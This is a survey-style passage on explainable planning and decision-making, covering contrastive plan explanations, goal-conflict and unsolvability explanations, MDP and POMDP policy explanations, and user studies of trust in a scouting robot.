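Each question gives the planner a new problem to solve, so answers could be slow. To measure this, Krarup and colleagues generated 840 random questions about 12 problems from planning competitions. For each problem, the median question added less than four seconds to the time the planner took to find a first solution. The constraints added by a question sometimes sped up planning by ruling out unpromising options.

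These times cover only the questions the planner could answer. It found no plan for 86 of the 840 questions within the limit, which was three minutes for most problems. Failures were most common for questions that forbid an action (30 of 120), the type participants had asked most often. Some of these actions may have been necessary, but the planner did not prove that, and a user learns little from a search that ran out of time. After 12 successive questions, each adding a constraint, the planner could still solve 20 of 30 problems within five minutes.

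The comparison also depends on how good the planner is. The method does not assume optimal plans, and for some hard problems a random constraint led to a better plan than the original. In one crate-stacking problem, it cut the duration from 256 to 171. A user's question can therefore expose a poor plan. But if the planner finds only a poor version of the user's alternative, the original will look better than it is, and this error is harder to notice. The thesis *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* reduces this risk by revising the model and planning again several times to look for a competitive plan that contains the user's alternative.

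### A consequence without a cause

Krarup and colleagues then asked 20 volunteers to use the program until they felt they understood the warehouse plan. Ten saw the full comparison, and ten saw the two plans side by side without colours or highlighted costs. The median answer on a five-point satisfaction questionnaire was 4 in the first group and 3 in the second. The reported p value of about one in ten million seems to come from counting each answer, rather than each person, as a separate data point, so it exaggerates the strength of the evidence. The study shows that people like having differences pointed out, but it doesn't show that an alternative plan improves their understanding, because both groups received alternative plans.

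The first group's written comments contain a more basic objection. One participant wanted "the logic behind the reason" for an action, another wanted the rules behind the plan, and a third wanted an explanation as a sentence. A second plan shows what would happen if the planner did as the user suggested, but not why. In the warehouse, the user can see that Jerry waits for 11 minutes, but has to work out that this is because Tom is using the only space at shelf 6. An agent that answers from a goal-plan tree has the opposite weakness. It gives reasons but no alternative plan, so the user can't check whether the alternative would be any better.

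Krarup and colleagues reply that people come to understand by asking several questions. A user puzzled by Jerry's wait might next ask why, in the original plan, Tom drives on to shelf 2 after finishing its work. Without that move, the job again takes 23.5 minutes, because Tom blocks shelf 1 and has to deliver the second pallet itself. After these two answers, the user may realise that the robots keep getting in each other's way.

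The reply is plausible, but the user must still find the cause and think of the questions that reveal it. Participants with the full comparison asked five questions on average, and nobody tested what they had learned. The program cannot determine this either, because a user may stop after being convinced, settling on a different plan or giving up. Krarup and colleagues suggest that a later version should compare how the actions in the two plans depend on one another. It could then report, for instance, that forbidding one action forced the planner to reach the same subgoal by another.

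### When the user wants too much

When no plan meets a user's request, perhaps because it requires more time or fuel than is available, the planner has no alternative to compare with the original plan. In *A new approach to plan-space explanation*, Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues proposed answering "why does the plan not achieve A?" with the goals that would become impossible if the planner had to achieve A.

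Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, built a tool around this idea. It looks for minimal unsolvable goal subsets, sets of goals that no plan can achieve together, although dropping any one goal makes the rest achievable. In their example, two trucks, each with fuel for three stretches of road, deliver five packages. The user has 11 wishes, including that the red truck avoid a certain road and that packages 0 and 2 travel in the same truck. These two wishes form one of ten minimal unsolvable subsets. If the user asks why the red truck does not avoid the road, the answer is that the two packages could then not share a truck.

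The same information can show a user what to give up. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, use the example of a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match are both in the evening, so they conflict. Let $G_{\text{true}}$ be the goals the current plan achieves and $A$ the goals the user asks about. The program takes every minimal conflict $C$ that lies within $G_{\text{true}} \cup A$ and reports what remains after removing $A$:

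$$\{\, C \setminus A \;:\; C \subseteq G_{\text{true}} \cup A \,\}.$$

If several sets remain, it keeps only those that contain no smaller remaining set. When a parent whose plan includes shopping and the match asks how to find time for dinner, only the set containing just the match is left, so the parent is told that the match would have to be dropped. *RADAR-X* (2020) applies a similar method to actions. When a user requests several actions that cannot all be part of one plan, it shows which combinations conflict or which are the largest that work.

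User tests of goal conflicts measure what people achieve, which Krarup's satisfaction questionnaire did not. Eifler and Hoffmann first ran a pilot in which six planning researchers chose goals for the truck example. Each goal was worth points, and the maximum was 14. The three who could ask questions all reached 9 points, after 6.3 attempts on average. The others averaged 7.3 points, or 8.5 without one person who gave up early. Six people are too few to show much. Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, then ran a study with 100 crowd workers in each of three planning domains. Those who could see the explanations found better trade-offs than those who could not.

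This is evidence of practical benefit, and Eifler and colleagues also take it as a sign of better understanding. But a list of conflicts would help people choose goals even if they didn't know why the goals conflict. The objection to alternative plans applies here too, since "you would have to cancel the match" leaves out the fact that both activities take place in the evening.

### Excuses and impossible waypoints

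Sometimes a task is unsolvable because of a fact about the world that the user could change. In *Coming Up with Good Excuses*, Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010) call a change that would make the task solvable an "excuse". According to the survey by Chakraborti and colleagues, these changes are to facts in the initial state that the agent's actions cannot alter, and finding them is itself a planning problem.

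When the fire door keeps the parcel robot out of the short corridor, one excuse is "I could have gone that way if a porter had been on duty." The task would also be solvable if the corridor had no fire door, but saying so is less helpful. A designer can rule out that excuse by giving each change a penalty, with a high one for rebuilding the corridor. Göbelbecker and colleagues showed that a program can find excuses in practical settings in reasonable time, but this result is about computing, not users. An advantage of excuses is that people can learn from them what to do next, provided they have the power to do it. Formal proofs that a task is unsolvable also exist, but Chakraborti and colleagues consider them too complicated for end users and recommend them for debugging.

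Failure is harder to explain in hybrid systems, which combine separate actions with quantities that change continuously, such as a car's speed or the water level in a tank. In general, no algorithm can decide whether a planning problem of this kind has a solution. When a planner finds no plan, the task may be impossible or the search may just have failed. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* addresses this by proving that no plan exists within a certain bound. The user then knows that the planner did not overlook a plan within that bound, though a longer one may exist.

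Sarwar and Ray (2025), in *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems*, go on to locate the obstacle. Their program finds waypoints, the parts of the problem that every successful plan would have to pass through, and checks whether the system can reach them. It then gives an unreachable waypoint as the explanation. If every route to the office used the same lift and the robot's battery would run out before it got there, the program would answer that the robot cannot reach the lift. This is more informative than saying that it cannot reach the office, although the user may still have to ask about the battery.

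### Asking in ordinary language

All these methods need a question in a form that the program can process, and choosing from a menu of action names is awkward. Fouilhé and colleagues put a language model between the user and the program that computes goal conflicts. The model has four jobs:

1. It suggests up to three questions that might be useful at the current stage.
2. It identifies the type of question the user has asked and the goals involved.
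3. It translates new wishes, such as never taking the children shopping, into logical formulas.
4. It turns the computed conflicts into a conversational answer.

Conventional programs still do the planning and search for conflicts. The suggestions were a response to a pilot study in which untrained people often struggled to think of questions and asked only a narrow range. This finding casts some doubt on the argument that users will reach an understanding if they keep asking.

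The main study gave 131 participants 15 minutes to plan a parent's afternoon. They could choose from 19 goals, each worth points, with 224 minimal conflicts among them. One group talked to the language model, and the other chose from fixed questions and received answers written from templates. The language-model group averaged 20.8 out of a possible 27 points and the template group 20.5, which is not a significant difference. But the language-model group rated the explanations as significantly more helpful.

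In the language-model group, people who asked more questions also scored higher (a correlation of 0.33), while the template group showed no such link. Fouilhé and colleagues see this as a sign that the conversation helps those who engage with it. That may be true, but participants chose how much to ask, and those who asked more may have been more capable or motivated. The model suggested about 62 percent of the questions, and half of the conversations ended after one question and answer.

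The researchers checked 100 of the questions by hand and found that the model had identified both the type of question and the goals correctly in 91. In most of the errors, the model either requested clarification it did not need or answered from the earlier conversation when it should have had the conflicts computed. The system ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model chosen for speed and cost, and a current model might well do better.

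The 91 percent covers only the translation of questions. The researchers switched off the translation of new wishes so that everyone would work on the same task, and they did not check whether the model's prose matched the computed conflicts. Users would also find mistakes in that prose harder to catch than misread questions. Before answering from a new computation, the interface shows users how it interpreted their question, but they have no such check on the answer, which may summarise dozens of conflicts in a sentence or two.

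## A course adviser that justifies its advice by expected rewards

When the outcomes of its actions are predictable, a planner can answer a user's question with a second plan, which the user can compare with the first step by step. Solving an MDP produces a policy rather than a single plan. The policy amounts to a table of actions for each state, with no goals or beliefs to cite. Each action is in the table because it had the highest expected total reward, averaged over everything that might follow.

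In *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) set out to explain such a policy to computer science students at the University of Waterloo in Canada. Each term, their program recommends two of seven elective courses, which gives it 21 pairs to choose from. Students have three terms to pass six electives, with at least one course in each of three areas. The MDP is factored, meaning each state is a combination of variables, such as the grade in each course. There are 117.4 million states. The transition probabilities come from the records of 14,000 students.

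Khan, Poupart and Black note in *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies* that an MDP, unlike an expert system such as MYCIN, has no rules to list. A trace of its reasoning would consist of calculations and general principles, such as maximising expected utility, which experts don't need to check. Giving the user the expected reward doesn't help much either. Poupart, Khan and Black (2010) point out in a talk, *Explaining Automated Policies for Sequential Decision Making*, that this number only expresses a preference unless it stands for something tangible like money or time.

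### Expected visits as reasons

The method therefore rewrites the value of a policy as a sum of terms that people can read. Let $\lambda(s)$ be the number of times the agent can expect to visit state $s$ when it starts in $s_0$ and follows the policy $\pi$, with later visits discounted:

$$\lambda(s') = \delta(s', s_0) + \gamma \sum_{s} p(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, \lambda(s).$$

Here $\delta(s', s_0)$ is 1 if $s'$ is the starting state and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers all the ways of arriving in $s'$ from another state. Multiplying visits by rewards gives the value of the policy:

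$$V^\pi(s_0) = \sum_{s} \lambda(s)\, R(s, \pi(s)).$$

This sum would have millions of terms for the course adviser, but many states carry the same reward for the same reason, and the method merges their terms. If finishing six electives earns 100 points, a single term covers every state in which the student has finished six.

Each term then fills in a template sentence. For example, the program recommends the courses CS343 and CS448 because they are likely to lead to six completed courses in the final term "about 0.86 times", and no other action gives a higher figure. The template uses "times" rather than a probability because an agent that can return to a state may visit it more than once.

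These sentences could mislead a student in two ways. The expected visits assume that the agent keeps following the policy, so the figure of 0.86 holds only for a student who also takes the recommended courses in later terms. The comparison with other actions is also very coarse. The program reports that a frequency is higher than for any other action only if it is at least twice the next highest, and otherwise calls it "as high". If the recommended pair gave a student a 79 percent chance of finishing and the next best pair 45 percent, the student would read that the chance with the recommended pair is as high as with any other, and might well conclude that the two pairs are equally good.

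### The fewest terms that prove the action best

One sentence is often not enough to justify an action, because a worse action can also be the one most likely to lead to some desirable outcome. Listing every term would justify the action but might overwhelm the user. Khan and colleagues therefore look for a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of terms that is enough to show that the chosen action is better than every alternative.

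Suppose an adviser rewards four outcomes, and the recommended pair of courses has these terms:

| Outcome | Expected visits | Reward | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six electives completed | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Three areas covered | 0.75 | 4 | 3 |
| A project course passed | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| A light final term | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |

The recommended pair is worth 10 in total and the runner-up 7.5. The first term is 5, which is not enough on its own to show that the recommendation is best. The first two terms add up to 8, so the recommended pair beats the runner-up even if its other two outcomes earn their minimum of 0. The explanation therefore has two sentences, one about completing the electives and one about covering the areas.

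In general, an explanation $E$ is sufficient if

$$\sum_{i \in E} \lambda_i r_i + \sum_{j \notin E} \lambda_j r_j^{\min} > Q^{\pi^*}(s_0, a)$$

for every other action $a$, where $r_j^{\min}$ is the lowest reward that the variable behind term $j$ can give. To find the smallest such set, the program sorts the terms by $\lambda_i (r_i - r_i^{\min})$, the amount each adds to the left-hand side, and includes them from the top until the inequality holds.

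Counting omitted terms at their minimum matters most when rewards can be negative. Suppose the adviser subtracts 4 points for failing a course and gives 0 for failing none, and the student has a 0.9 chance of failing none. That outcome contributes 0 to the value, but if the explanation omits it, the rule counts it as 0.9 × (−4) = −3.6. An outcome with zero reward can therefore be an important reason for an action, because it means avoiding something bad. The rule also keeps the explanation the same if a designer rescales all the rewards or adds a constant to them, neither of which changes the best policy.

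Only the program can check the proof behind its explanation. Poupart and colleagues give an example in which the best pair of courses is worth 162 and the runner-up 93. The chance of covering three areas contributes 95, which is more than 93, so this term alone is enough to justify the recommendation. The student learns that the chance is 95 percent, but not that it is worth 95 points or that the runner-up is worth 93. Without those numbers, the explanation is true and relevant but doesn't prove to the student that the recommended pair is best.

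### Students and caregivers

For the course adviser, Khan and colleagues generated explanations for 182 starting states. Of the four possible terms, 134 explanations needed only one and the other 48 needed two. These low counts are less impressive than they look because no explanation could have needed more than two terms. Each of the two reward variables has only two values, and a term with the lower value adds nothing to the proof.

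Their second program, which prompts people with dementia while they wash their hands, is a better test of explanation length because its value has 19 terms. Across 382 starting states, explanations needed between two and six of those terms. In both programs, explanations tended to be longer when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best. Once the program had worked out the policy, computing an explanation on a laptop of the time took about one second for the course adviser and four for the handwashing assistant.

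The handwashing explanations are for caregivers who want to know whether a prompt makes sense. In one example, the program recommends doing nothing because this leads to clean and dry hands about 0.71 times, more than any other action would, and to giving no prompt about 12.71 times. A caregiver could easily misread 12.71 as a count of the steps without a prompt. With a discount factor of 0.95 over 100 steps, the discounted visits to all states add up to just under 20, so 12.71 is well over half of the possible total. Khan and colleagues suggest reading the discount as a 5 percent chance that the process ends after each step, but did not test whether caregivers could use this interpretation. They also treated the whole state as observable, although the original assistant was a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

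Thirty-seven computer science students evaluated the course adviser. Each saw five recommendations with explanations, three from the program and two from human advisers, which produced 111 ratings of the program's explanations. Students said they understood the explanation without further information in 59 percent of cases, believed it was accurate in 76 percent, and said it gave them extra information that helped them decide in 71 percent. But in 69 percent they wanted more information, mostly about their interests, their career plans and the difficulty of the courses, none of which the model covered.

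Students initially disagreed with the recommendation in 26 cases, and the explanation changed their minds in nine. In most of the others, they objected because of something the model left out. Khan and colleagues reasonably take the nine cases as a sign that the explanations influenced students, but nobody checked whether the new decisions were better for them.

Sixty-five percent of the students found the human advisers' explanations easier to understand. When asked which was most convincing, 57 percent chose both kinds together, 32 percent the adviser's alone and 11 percent the program's alone. Students also kept asking why the recommended pair was better than one they had in mind. Khan and colleagues responded by adding a comparison that fills in the same sentences for the student's preferred pair, so that the explanation answers a contrastive question. *An english-language argumentation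 interface for explanation generation with Markov decision processes* (Dodson, Mattei and colleagues, 2013) describes a more interactive program, also for academic advising, that explains an MDP's recommendations in ordinary English.

The study doesn't show that students understood the policy better, because it had no group without explanations and no test of understanding. Earlier research on training power-plant operators did measure learning. *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues, 2008) reports that trainees who received explanations with an MDP's recommendations needed significantly fewer attempts to complete a task without errors. An expert wrote those explanations by hand. The researchers noticed that each one began with the most important variable in the situation, so they wrote a program to find that variable. The program changes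 one variable at a time and selects the one that can change the expected reward most. Its choices generally agreed with the expert's in a sample of 30 situations, but it did not produce the explanations the trainees received.

### Giving up one objective for another

Expected visits show what an action is likely to achieve but not what the agent gave up to achieve it. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, explain a whole policy by comparing it with others that the agent could reasonably have chosen. Their robot delivers packages in a building and tries to save time, avoid collisions and keep out of private areas. Its cost function is a weighted sum,

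$$C(s,a) = \sum_i k_i\, c_i(s,a),$$

where $c_i$ measures one objective, such as travel time, and the weight $k_i$ expresses how much that objective matters.

For each objective that could be better, the program solves the MDP again with the constraint that this objective must improve by a certain amount. It looks for a Pareto-optimal alternative, meaning that no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. The designer has to choose the size of the improvement carefully, because the user learns little from an alternative that saves two seconds. The program then uses a template to explain what the robot would gain, what it would lose and that it judged the gain not worth the loss. For instance, a more direct route would take five minutes less but raise the expected number of collisions by 0.4. If an objective already has its best possible value, the program just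 reports that.

This resembles the alternative plans of Krarup and colleagues, but the program picks the alternatives itself and gives a preference as the reason for rejecting them. It also puts into words numbers that would mean nothing to a user. Intrusiveness, for example, has no natural unit, so the program reports that the robot will be somewhat intrusive at two locations and not intrusive at five.

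Unlike Winikoff and Chakraborti and colleagues, Sukkerd and colleagues tested the explanations on a task in which the robot could be wrong. They gave each participant a price for every objective, such as one dollar per second of travel, and asked whether the robot's route was the best one at those prices. In half of the scenarios, the robot had planned with priorities that differed from the participant's. All participants saw the route on a map with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, and one group also saw explanations with one to three alternatives. The analysis covered 99 people, who each answered three questions.

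Explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 3.8, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.0 to 7.1. For a typical participant and question, the published coefficients imply these chances of being right:

| | Robot shared the user's priorities | Robot had other priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 68% | 44% |
| With explanations | 89% | 75% |

Without explanations, people did worse than chance at noticing that the robot was pursuing the wrong priorities, and they were just as confident in those cases as in the others. Explanations raised confidence by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4, but here people's judgement improved too.

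The result is one of the more useful in this field, because people need to know when to overrule an agent. It is less clear whether it measures how well participants understand the robot's reasoning, which is what Sukkerd and colleagues intend. A participant with a calculator could work out the cost of each alternative and reject the robot's route if one was cheaper, without thinking about the robot's priorities. Real users also rarely know what a minute or a collision is worth to them in dollars.

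### Which variable caused the choice?

The methods of Khan, Elizalde and Sukkerd each cover one part of an MDP. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, cover all the parts with a single definition of cause, taken from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. They represent the calculation of the policy as a graph in which rewards, probabilities and the values of later states feed into the choice of action. They then change some of these inputs and check whether the action changes.

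The parcel robot loses a point per minute. If the long corridor took six minutes instead of four, its value would fall to −6, below the short corridor's −5, and the robot would take the short corridor. The length of the long corridor is therefore a cause of the robot's choice. The chance of meeting a cart is also a cause, because the robot would take the short corridor if that chance fell from one half to below one third.

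Some variables make a difference only in combination with others. In the definition, the current value of a variable is a cause if changing it, perhaps together with a set $W$ of other variables, changes the action, and if restoring it brings the action back even when some or all of $W$ stay changed. Its responsibility is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1 + |W|},$$

so a variable that can change the action by itself scores 1, and one that needs a single other change scores ½. The algorithm, called MeanRESP, also takes into account how many of the possible changes would alter the action. Trying every combination takes exponentially longer as the number of variables grows, so for larger problems the algorithm tries a random sample.

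Nashed and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that can reach several goals and a repair station. When a repair costs one point, the method lists the rewards of goals 1 and 3 as causes of the robot's turning left. When a repair earns two points, the method no longer lists goal 1, although it is still worth 80 points. The robot can now collect points by having itself repaired over and over, so it will never visit goal 1. An engineer who expected to see goal 1 among the causes would have good reason to check the reward for repairs, but an ordinary user without that expectation would probably not notice the problem.

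*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Goldman and colleagues, 2022) had already described the first of two user studies, in which 189 people watched three clips of a simulated car on a motorway and ranked seven explanations of what it did. Four explanations came from the causal method and cited the current state, the values of possible future states, rewards or transition probabilities. The other three came from methods by Elizalde, by Khan, and by Wang and colleagues, who designed theirs for POMDPs.

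| Rank | Explanation | What it cites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (tie) | Causal | Current state |
| 1 (tie) | Causal | Possible future states |
| 3 | Elizalde | Current state |
| 4 (tie) | Causal | Rewards |
| 4 (tie) | Causal | Transition probabilities |
| 6 | Khan | Rewards |
| 7 | Wang | Probabilities |

Nashed and colleagues stress that participants preferred the causal version of each type to its rival. In one case, Elizalde's method explained that the car moved to the right lane because it was in the left one. The causal method added that a collision was two seconds away and the right lane was empty. But Elizalde's simple method ranked above the causal explanations that cited rewards and probabilities, so the type of information seems to have mattered at least as much as the causal analysis. This fits Miller's view that probabilities make poor explanations. Khan's low rank deserves some caution,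 because the researchers put every explanation into the same short "because" sentence, which has little room for his comparisons with other actions.

In the second study, about 200 people were told that they were either passengers or drivers who could take over the car, and they saw one causal explanation per clip. The two groups' ratings differed significantly only for explanations that cited possible future states. Most often, people somewhat agreed that an explanation increased their trust and understanding, but there was again no comparison group without explanations. Nashed and colleagues left it to future research to test whether explanations help users predict the agent's behaviour or work with it better.

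### When the model is wrong

Proving that an action is best in the model does not show that the model's probabilities or rewards are right. The Waterloo students who kept disagreeing with the program, for example, cared about careers and interests that its reward function left out, so a better proof would not have persuaded them, and arguably should not have.

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot justify the transition or reward function. They argue that an MDP's arithmetic is reliable, so people should check its inputs, and that an explanation helps by showing which inputs determined the recommendation. This defence is reasonable for designers, since nobody can inspect millions of states one by one.

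But a minimal explanation leaves out some of the inputs that need checking. In the example with two sufficient terms, the recommendation depends on the runner-up pair's value of 7.5, which the student never sees. If the records date from years when one course in that pair had an unusually strict examiner, a fairer estimate might be 11, more than the recommended pair's 10. The advice would then be wrong, even though both sentences of the explanation could still be true.

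In a doctoral thesis, *Policy Explanation and Model Refinement in Decision-Theoretic Planning*, Khan (2013) treats an expert's rejection of an explanation as a sign that the model is faulty. A program turns the expert's preferred action into a constraint on the probabilities and rewards, then adjusts them so that the policy chooses that action. This lets the user correct the agent, but it relies on the user being right. In nine of the 26 disagreements at Waterloo, a program that adjusted its model at the first objection would have adopted an opinion that the student soon gave up. An objection also doesn't show which number to change. A student may reject a course because the program overestimates the chance of passing it or because the course is boring.

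Trade-off explanations deal with part of the problem, since they helped people notice that a robot had the wrong priorities. But Sukkerd's participants had to take the expected times and collisions as given, and if a robot underestimated collisions, its comparison would mislead them. Checking such estimates requires comparing them with what actually happens. For a course adviser, a university could compare the predicted grades with the grades later students receive.

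## A scouting robot that reports how sure it is

A robot that searches buildings for gunmen often cannot observe what matters most, unlike the course adviser, which could look up everything its model needed, such as a student's past grades. The robot bases its advice on a calculated probability, so its user has to decide how far to rely on that advice.

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) studied that decision with a simulated military task. A human teammate must search eight buildings in a foreign town. The robot enters each building first, carrying a camera that can detect gunmen, a microphone that picks up conversations, and a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It then declares the building safe or dangerous. The teammate chooses whether to put on protective gear, which takes about 30 seconds. Entering a dangerous building without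 gear is fatal, and the team has to search the whole town again. The teammate therefore learns at every building whether the robot was right.

### From a sensor reading to a recommendation

The robot is a POMDP agent, so it acts on a belief state $b$, which gives a probability to every possible state. When it takes action $a$ and receives observation $o$, it calculates a new belief state:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\, \sum_s p(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b, a)}.$$

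The observation function $O$ gives the probability of each reading in each state, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Scanning a building does not change what is inside, so here the sum equals the old probability of $s'$.

Suppose one building in five is dangerous. A sensor detects danger 80 percent of the time and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of safe buildings. If it raises an alarm, the probability of danger goes up from 0.2 to

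$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.16}{0.24} \approx 0.67.$$

If it stays silent, the probability of danger falls to 0.04 / 0.76, or about 0.05. Suppose also that wearing the gear loses 1 point and meeting danger without it loses 10. The expected loss from going in unprotected is then 10 times the probability of danger, so wearing the gear is better whenever that probability is above 0.1. The robot should therefore recommend gear after an alarm but not after silence.

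A second sensor with the same error rates may disagree with the first. If the camera finds nothing but the microphone picks up a hostile conversation, the probability of danger rises from 0.05 to about 0.31, provided the two sensors err independently. The robot could truthfully report that it is 69 percent confident the building is safe. At these costs, people should wear the gear unless the robot is more than 90 percent confident, but many would take the report as a reason to leave it off.

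### A sentence for each part of the model

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, explain how a program can turn each part of such a model into English. Like the course adviser, it fills in template sentences. After an alarm from the chemical sensor in the example above, the templates would produce sentences like these:

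| Part of the POMDP | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Action | "I think the doctor's office is dangerous." |
| Observation | "My sensor has detected dangerous chemicals." |
| Belief state | "I am 67 percent confident about this assessment." |
| Sensor reliability | "My sensor misses dangerous chemicals 20 percent of the time." |
| Expected outcome | "There is a 67 percent chance that you will be injured without gear." |
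| Rewards | "Going in without gear is dangerous. The gear will slow you down a little." |

The belief state and the expected outcome share a number here only because danger always injures an unprotected person. To calculate the chance of injury, the program weights the chance in each state by the probability of that state:

$$\sum_s b(s)\, \Pr(\text{injury} \mid s, \text{no gear}).$$

If danger injured only half of the people who met it unprotected, the figure in the outcome sentence would be 33 percent, but the confidence would still be 67 percent.

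To write the last sentence, the program calculates a separate expected reward for each goal, such as keeping the teammate alive and finishing quickly, then chooses the wording based on whether each reward is positive or negative. The user learns that the two goals conflict, but not how much time the robot would spend to avoid a given risk.

### When the robot is sometimes wrong

The experiments tested two of these parts, observations and the belief state. Half of the robots were always right. The others had a faulty camera that overlooked gunmen, so they wrongly declared about one building in six safe. Some robots gave only their assessment, while others added readings from two sensors, readings from all three, or a confidence level. The analysis covered 202 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, each of whom worked with one robot for three missions. *Trust Calibration* reports the same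 averages for the conditions it covers, so the two papers describe the same experiment rather than a study and its replication.

With the unreliable robot, the type of explanation mattered a great deal:

| Unreliable robot | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |
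| Correct decisions about gear | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |

The results in the last two columns are significantly better than those in the first two on every measure, but do not differ significantly from each other. Someone who always followed the robot would have been correct about 83 percent of the time. People who got no explanation did worse than that, while those who heard a confidence level did better. To do better, they must have overruled the robot mostly when it was wrong.

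The two-sensor version covered the camera and the weapons sensor but left out the microphone. A participant might work out that the camera was faulty but still not know whether a building was safe when the camera detected nobody. A hostile conversation picked up by the microphone suggested that the camera had missed gunmen. The confidence level reflected the same conflict, because it fell when the sensors disagreed.

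When the robot was reliable, the explanations made no significant difference to any of these measures. Participants made 88 to 93 percent of their decisions correctly, whether they received no explanation, three readings or a confidence level. Wang and colleagues suggest that people had no reason to study the explanations of a robot that never made a mistake.

Two features of the experiment weaken the comparison for the unreliable robot. The better explanations were added only in a second round, after the two-sensor version had produced disappointing results, so the groups with the best results were not recruited alongside the group without explanations. Also, all 18 people excluded for incomplete data had been assigned a robot that gave explanations, so the people who remained in those groups may have been more diligent than average. This seems unlikely to account for a difference of 20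 percentage points in correct decisions, but it could have enlarged the difference.

The trust ratings are harder to interpret. When the robots reported a confidence level, people trusted the unreliable robot's ability almost as much as the reliable one's (6.15 and 6.18). Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem a problem, because explanations should help people judge a poor robot correctly, not like it more. They reply that a robot that reports its uncertainty is more useful than one that makes the same mistakes without warning. People's decisions support this view, but the ratings alone would not have shown which robot had the broken camera.

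### Confidence, appearance and apologies

In a follow-up experiment, reported in *Is It My Looks?*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2018) did ask people what was broken. They recruited 61 students at a US military academy. Each student completed eight missions of 15 buildings, with a different robot each time. Each robot was wrong about three of the buildings, and half of the robots stated their confidence.

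| | No explanation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Followed the robot's advice | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions about gear | 69.0% | 85.1% |
| Correctly named the parts that needed repair | 41.4% | 27.5% |

Wang and colleagues point out that people who heard the robot's confidence followed its advice about 80 percent of the time, which matches how often it was right. Someone who ignored a fifth of the advice at random would match that figure too, so the number of correct decisions is better evidence. Together, the averages imply that when people without a confidence level overruled the robot, it was almost always right, whereas people with one were justified in about 60 percent of their objections.

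People who heard a confidence level felt that they understood the robot better, but they were worse at naming its faulty parts. Wang and colleagues suspect that these people relied on the number, while the others had to work out for themselves what was wrong. The Ms. Pacman study showed the same gap between felt and actual understanding, but here the explanation also improved people's decisions, so people apparently need different information to use a robot than to repair it.

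The experiment also varied the robot's appearance. After the first mission, people trusted a robot that looked like a dog less than one that looked like a machine (3.58 against 4.39). The researchers had expected the opposite, because people trust dogs. The difference disappeared from the second mission on, by which time people had seen how such robots performed.

Some of the robots also admitted each mistake and promised to update their algorithms after the mission, but this had no significant effect overall. Each robot left after one mission, so participants never saw whether it kept its promise.

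### A robot that learns during the mission

*My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) describes a later version that did learn on the job. This robot used reinforcement learning without a POMDP model, so it had no belief state to report. It represented its current policy as a decision tree, a series of tests on the sensor readings that ends in a recommendation. The path through the tree explained each decision, for example that the robot classified a place as dangerous because its sensor had detected chemicals. After each update, changes in the tree showed what the robot had learned.

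Participants searched 45 buildings with a robot that gave no explanation, explained its decisions, or explained both its decisions and its learning. Participants who got both explanations followed the robot significantly more often than the other two groups and made significantly more correct decisions. The difference in compliance was mainly in how often they followed its advice not to wear gear.

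In one example, the robot admits a mistake and says that it has updated its model but would still give the same recommendation for the same readings. This is more useful than a promise to improve, because the teammate knows that the mistake may happen again. The sensor readings followed a script, so every participant encountered the same errors. *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reports that two of the five errors were deadly and three were harmless.

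The script also let Gurney and colleagues check what people's ratings measure. In this experiment and the 2016 one, people who had made more correct decisions rated the robot as more benevolent, even after controlling for the type of robot and how often people had followed it. Each additional correct choice went with a rating about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale. The evidence was much weaker for ratings of the robot's ability, which the trust results above rely on. Still, explanations may raise people's opinion of the robot simply by helping them succeed.

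### Can people use a stated probability?

The reconnaissance participants had to decide whether to rely on the robot, and a probability can help with that even if it explains very little. Their results therefore need not conflict with Miller's advice that probabilities probably don't matter, or with the low rank of an explanation modelled on Wang's method in the driving study by Nashed and colleagues. Both of those findings concern what makes a satisfying answer to "why?".

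They may not have used it as a probability, either. Wang and colleagues suggest that a teammate could learn a rule of thumb, such as ignoring the robot when its confidence is below 75 percent. People who find out after every building whether the robot was right can learn such a rule, but a patient who hears one confidence level about one diagnosis can't.

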